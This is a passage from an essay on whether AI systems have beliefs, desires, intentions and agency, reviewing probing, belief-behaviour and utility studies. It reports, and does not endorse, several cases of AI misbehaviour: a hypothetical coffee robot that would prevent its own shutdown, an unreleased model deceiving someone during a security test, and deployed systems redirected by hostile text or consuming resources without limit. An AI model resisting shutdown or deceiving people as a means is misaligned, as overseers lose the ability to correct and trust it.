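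In the most closely studied model, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect from the fourth layer. But between the fourth and tenth layers, it scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". It had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not". In the middle layers, the same probe handled both kinds of sentence. Truth directions for sums and longer counting problems appeared in even later layers, and probes generalised poorly from simple facts to multi-step problems. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction.

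These results are evidence against a single truth direction that works everywhere, and so against a high score for uniformity, but they are weaker evidence against belief. Ana has no belief about whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) is 13 until she works it out, so it isn't surprising that a model evaluates a sum later than a claim about Paris. The poor generalisation between tasks is stronger evidence against belief, though the models had only two to nine billion adjustable parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

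A successful probe may also be detecting something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes, which generalised well to other sets of statements, might be tracking how coherent or likely a sentence is. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three flawed assumptions in existing methods and propose a probe with more than two categories. A probe that must label every statement true or false cannot show that the model has no view.

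A belief can also be strong without being stable. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a test on 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the researchers added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Misleading information can change a person's mind too, and it should sometimes change the answers of a model that treats what it reads as evidence. But someone who gave up two-thirds of her surest answers this way would be hard to predict from her beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact agreement with the laws of probability inside models and proposes measuring how far models depart from those laws, which is sensible because people's beliefs also break them.

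### One number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a model's beliefs help an observer predict what it will do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has the secret role of werewolf. In the third, it forecast the results of social science experiments.

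For each case, they used 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, for instance that a certain player was the werewolf. The other 13 asked for decisions that depended on it, such as whether to vote to eliminate that player. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 responses by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

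log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of *z*,

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. Suppose *z* is 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, and α is 0. If β is 1, the model acts 80% of the time. If β is 3, the odds of acting are 4³, or 64 to 1, and it acts about 98% of the time. A large β therefore describes a model that acts almost whenever its belief passes a threshold.

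They estimated *z* from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weak models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, one plain question about the probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) used a different method and found a similar trend, with larger models more often passing checks on the consistency of their beliefs.

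This is the best evidence so far that something in these models functions as a belief, because it connects a model's reports to its choices. A system with only one response could easily pass such a test. For example, the bend in a thermostat's metal strip predicts everything the thermostat does, but a thermostat does only one thing. These models responded to 16 different prompts. Still, each case involved only one uncertain fact and one choice, and a sceptic can accept all the results and deny that *z* is a belief.

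Smolin and Wilder also asked which system has the belief. They had two models write out their reasoning about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. So two copies of the same model can reach different views of the same case. If we call these views beliefs, some of them belong to a model partway through a particular text, not to the model in general.

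### What moves an artificial agent

A reinforcement learner seems to have an obvious motive, its reward. But the CoinRun program that ran past the coin had learned to reach the end of the level, although its designers had rewarded it for reaching the coin. The mathematics of reward doesn't settle what a program wants either. Reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which Benthall and Clark (2025) discuss in *Validity Is What You Need*. With deterministic results, it is

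*V*(*x*) = max over *a* of [*F*(*x*, *a*) + β*V*(*T*(*x*, *a*))].

The value *V* of a situation *x* is the reward *F* for the best available act *a*, plus the value of the situation *T* that the act leads to, discounted by β. Benthall and Clark warn that this equation has many trivial solutions. If every reward is 0, for example, then *V* = 0 satisfies it and every act is as good as any other. This is the constant utility function again, which can't be used to predict behaviour because it fits all behaviour. The equation is informative only together with evidence about which rewards the program adapts to.

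Researchers can ask language models directly about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this, calculated utilities from the answers, and tested whether the utilities obey the expected-utility formula and whether the models' choices maximise them. They conclude that the models have coherent value systems that emerged in training and go beyond repeating its biases. They also use the utilities to study traits such as political values, attitudes to the future and willingness to accept correction.

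The method resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's and has the same main limitation. The utilities summarise the choices, regardless of what produced them. A novelist could answer hundreds of questions as a fictional character, and the answers might yield excellent utilities for that character. To count as a desire, a state also has to move the system towards what it represents. Choosing between two states of the world in a questionnaire doesn't bring about either one, so it would be much stronger evidence of desire if the same ranking guided what a model does when it has tools.

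Preferences can also depend on the wording of the question. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models made systematically different choices when the same decision problem was worded differently. A preference ranking obtained with one kind of question may thus partly reflect the question. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models they tested. That makes coherent preferences in such models more plausible, but it doesn't confirm Mazeika and colleagues' results, since Smolin and Wilder specified the payoffs and didn't ask about the models' own preferences.

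### Choosing means

The same experiment is a good test of whether a model can choose an action that suits a goal. Smolin and Wilder gave each model the payoffs in three forms. The table shows one set of equivalent instructions, adapted to Werewolf.

| Form | Instruction | Vote against the player if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Vote if the player is more than 33.3% likely to be the werewolf | 33.3% |
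| Bet | A vote gains 2 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 if not | 33.3% |
| Cost of errors | Sparing the werewolf is twice as bad as eliminating an innocent player | 33.3% |

If the probability that a player is the werewolf is *p*, voting has an expected utility of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above a threshold of one third. Other versions of the instructions had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that assigns a 25% probability to a player being the werewolf should decline this bet, which is worth −0.25, but accept one that gains 4 points, which is worth 0.25.

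Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder compare in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this need not be irrational, since a risk-averse agent might do the same. Overall, expected utility describes the strongest model's choices in these problems better than it describes people's answers to Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, but the comparison is rough because the instructions gave the models the utilities, while people had to supply their own.

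These were also single decisions. Benthall and Clark point out that a program with 90% accuracy at each step will complete four steps without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), if the errors are independent and it never corrects them. A model can therefore be good at choosing means and still be poor at reaching ends that take many steps.

Longer tasks also let a system find means that nobody suggested. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. To succeed, it must get beans, work the espresso machine, and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. On their definition, the robot intends all three, even if nobody gave it a desire to stay switched on, because it would skip any step whose result was guaranteed anyway.

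Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, treats a report from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as anecdotal evidence of such goals in a real system. During a security test, a model that Anthropic had not yet released tried to deceive somebody in pursuit of its assigned goal. This single episode is consistent with the model choosing deception as a means, but also with less interesting explanations, such as the model imitating similar episodes in its training text. Researchers could use Ward and colleagues' test to help distinguish these explanations, by repeating the task with the deception unnecessary and checking whether the model still tried it.

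### Whether artificial agents keep their intentions

An intention has to do more than produce the next step. Ana's intention to have the filling on Friday rules out a meeting at ten, persists after a colleague tells her a horror story, and ends when she has had the filling or learns that she can't have it.

A simple reinforcement learner with a fixed policy has no separate state that commits it to a plan. It responds to the present situation, much like the planner that Cheng and colleagues compared with people. It can look persistent if heading for the same restaurant is still the best choice, but it won't stick to a restaurant merely because it chose it earlier. A reinforcement learner with a memory could learn to stick to its plans if that earned more reward.

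A bare language model starts each new conversation in the same state, so anything it has decided has to be recorded in the text. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, the reasoning a model had already written affected the probabilities it gave afterwards. A written plan could similarly constrain later choices, although the experiment measured beliefs, not plans.

When the model runs in a loop, its notes can preserve the plan after the conversation ends. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a system may still lack lasting commitments even if it has a model, memory, tools and planning, because commitments depend on how those parts are organised. Suppose Ana's assistant stores the sentence "Filling on Friday at ten". If a later step never retrieves that sentence, or retrieves it but weighs the filling against the meeting from scratch, the sentence has not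 functioned as an intention. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, and he works for Wyrde AI, but his point follows directly from the functional definition of a mental state.

Ferreira also notes a gap in the BDI tradition. Even a firm intention doesn't determine when to act on it, or whether to act, ask, wait or do nothing. Ana's assistant may be fully committed to the appointment and still have to decide whether to wake her at six to tell her the dentist is running late. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. He thinks most present systems avoid it because a request or a schedule triggers them.

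Two of the recurring failures that Foster lists in deployed systems look like opposite failures of commitment. Sometimes hostile text that a system reads while working redirects its behaviour, which suggests that it gives up its goal too easily. Sometimes a system keeps consuming resources without limit. One of many possible causes is that it doesn't recognise when a goal has been achieved or has become hopeless. BDI programs are more likely to fail in the second way, as when a program in Jason keeps a goal that Ana has already achieved herself. A system that runs a language model in a loop can fail in both ways.

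Researchers could measure an assistant's commitment by giving it a task that takes several days, such as arranging a doctor's appointment, and changing one thing at a time. A well-committed assistant would give up the appointment if the surgery closed, usually keep it if a better one came up, and ignore a stranger's email telling it to do something else. The logics of commitment are more useful here as tests than as a description, since nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that it will pass them.

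### Several systems at once

Developers often divide a task among several copies of a language model, each with its own role, and call the result a multi-agent system. Benthall and Clark compare this to splitting a long program into subroutines, which may make the program work better but doesn't create new motives or goals. If one copy plans Ana's journey and another checks the plan, calling them two agents adds no information to a diagram of the software.

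This seems right about many products, but it can't be right about every possible arrangement, because the functional definition doesn't depend on how a developer divided the work. Smolin and Wilder found that one copy's answers help predict another's, but usually less well than they predict its own. Copies can therefore start with much in common and still come to disagree, which gives them something to coordinate.

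Cooperation between copies of a model is harder to interpret because the copies are so similar. If two copies both choose the café in Hi-Lo, they may have gone through the same reasoning, and would have met even if neither had considered the other. If they instead exchange messages and divide up a task, coincidence can't be the whole explanation, but they still may not share an intention. Under Bratman's conditions, they share one only if each adjusts its plans to the other's and intends that the other's plans succeed. Levesque and colleagues would add that an agent that learns the goal is hopeless should try to tell the others. Experimenters could test both requirements by giving bad news to one member of a group and watching what it does.

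Cooperation between a person and an artificial assistant is less equal than Ana and Ben's. Ferreira describes most such cases as delegation under a mandate, which defines what the assistant may do on the person's behalf and which the person can revoke. By contrast, neither party to one of Gilbert's joint commitments can cancel it alone. If Ana cancels a booking while her assistant is halfway through making it, she owes the assistant no explanation. The assistant does have something like Ben's duty to report back, but it owes this to Ana because she delegated the task, whether or not they share an intention.

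### Are any of these systems agents?

List thinks we already have good reasons to regard many AI systems as intentional agents. If we looked only at their low-level algorithms, we would miss much of what they can do, and he counts that as evidence of agency.

List answers the objection that such a system is just a mechanism by pointing out that the same thing can be described at several levels. A person is also a collection of cells, none of which knows what it is doing. A doctor may need to describe Ana that way, but someone who wants to know why she is on the bus to the surgery needs to know about her tooth and her plans. This is a good answer to the claim that a mechanical description excludes agency. It doesn't show that any particular program needs the higher-level description, and List is more concerned with setting out the criteria than with judging current systems.

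Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons. His claim fits the distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in rats. A program that uses a model to predict the results of its actions can change its behaviour as soon as a result loses value, whereas one that has only learned which responses earned rewards must first learn from further experience that those responses have become less rewarding.

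Freire, Nahon and colleagues are more cautious in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). They accept that some systems, which they call "agentic tools", pursue goals with a degree of independence, but they distinguish this from having intentions of the kind people have. Fluent conversation is poor evidence of such intentions because people attribute minds very readily. Users credited the 1960s chatbot ELIZA with understanding based on superficial cues. A modern chatbot that keeps up the impression for longer may only be creating a more convincing illusion. This is a reason to distrust users' impressions of a system, but it is a weaker objection to experiments like Smolin and Wilder's, which test predictions.

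Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree. According to Fourie, he distinguishes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A chess program plans many moves ahead but can affect only the board. A language model with access to Ana's email and bank account may plan less well but affect much more. Scoring a system on each dimension is more informative than a yes or no, but people who agree on every score can still disagree about how to weigh the dimensions and whether an agent needs a minimum score on each.

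The clearest denial comes from the enactivists, who base agency on the way living things maintain themselves. Fourie reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply three conditions and conclude that current language models are not agents:

- Individuality: the system itself produces the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: what counts as success or failure depends on what the system needs in order to go on existing.
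- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and is not just pushed about by them.

A bacterium meets all three conditions because it builds its own membrane, dies if it takes in too little food, and swims towards sugar. A language model's boundary is wherever its engineers draw it, and the quality of its answers has no effect on the file that stores it. Running the model in a loop might help with the third condition, because the system then decides what to look up and when, but it does little for the other two.

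### Which disagreements are about facts

List and the enactivists disagree about what the word "agent" should mean, but they could agree about every experiment described so far. If a language model turned out to have stable beliefs, coherent preferences and firm intentions, it would meet List and Pettit's definition but not the enactivists', because it still wouldn't maintain itself. A residents' association has a strong claim to be an agent on List's definition, but at best a doubtful one on the enactivists'. A bacterium has a strong claim on the enactivists' definition, while on List's its claim depends on whether it represents anything.

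Definitions can still be better or worse for a purpose. Knowing that a booking assistant doesn't produce its own boundary is of little help in predicting what it will do, but it may matter a good deal to someone who wonders whether anything can go well or badly *for* the assistant. So the two definitions conflict only if one definition has to serve every purpose.

Shanahan and Levinstein disagree partly about the factual question of whether a given model has a state that tracks truth and guides its output. The newer evidence favours Levinstein and Herrmann's view that predicting text is compatible with having such a state. But Shanahan also argued that a chatbot can't have beliefs because it doesn't share a world with the people who talk to it, and a better probe would not settle that argument. Whether a system with tools and a memory shares enough of our world depends partly on what belief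 requires.

The questions about commitment and cooperation are the most clearly factual. Ana can find out whether her assistant will keep Friday's appointment when a stranger emails it an instruction to cancel, without deciding whether to call the assistant an agent.
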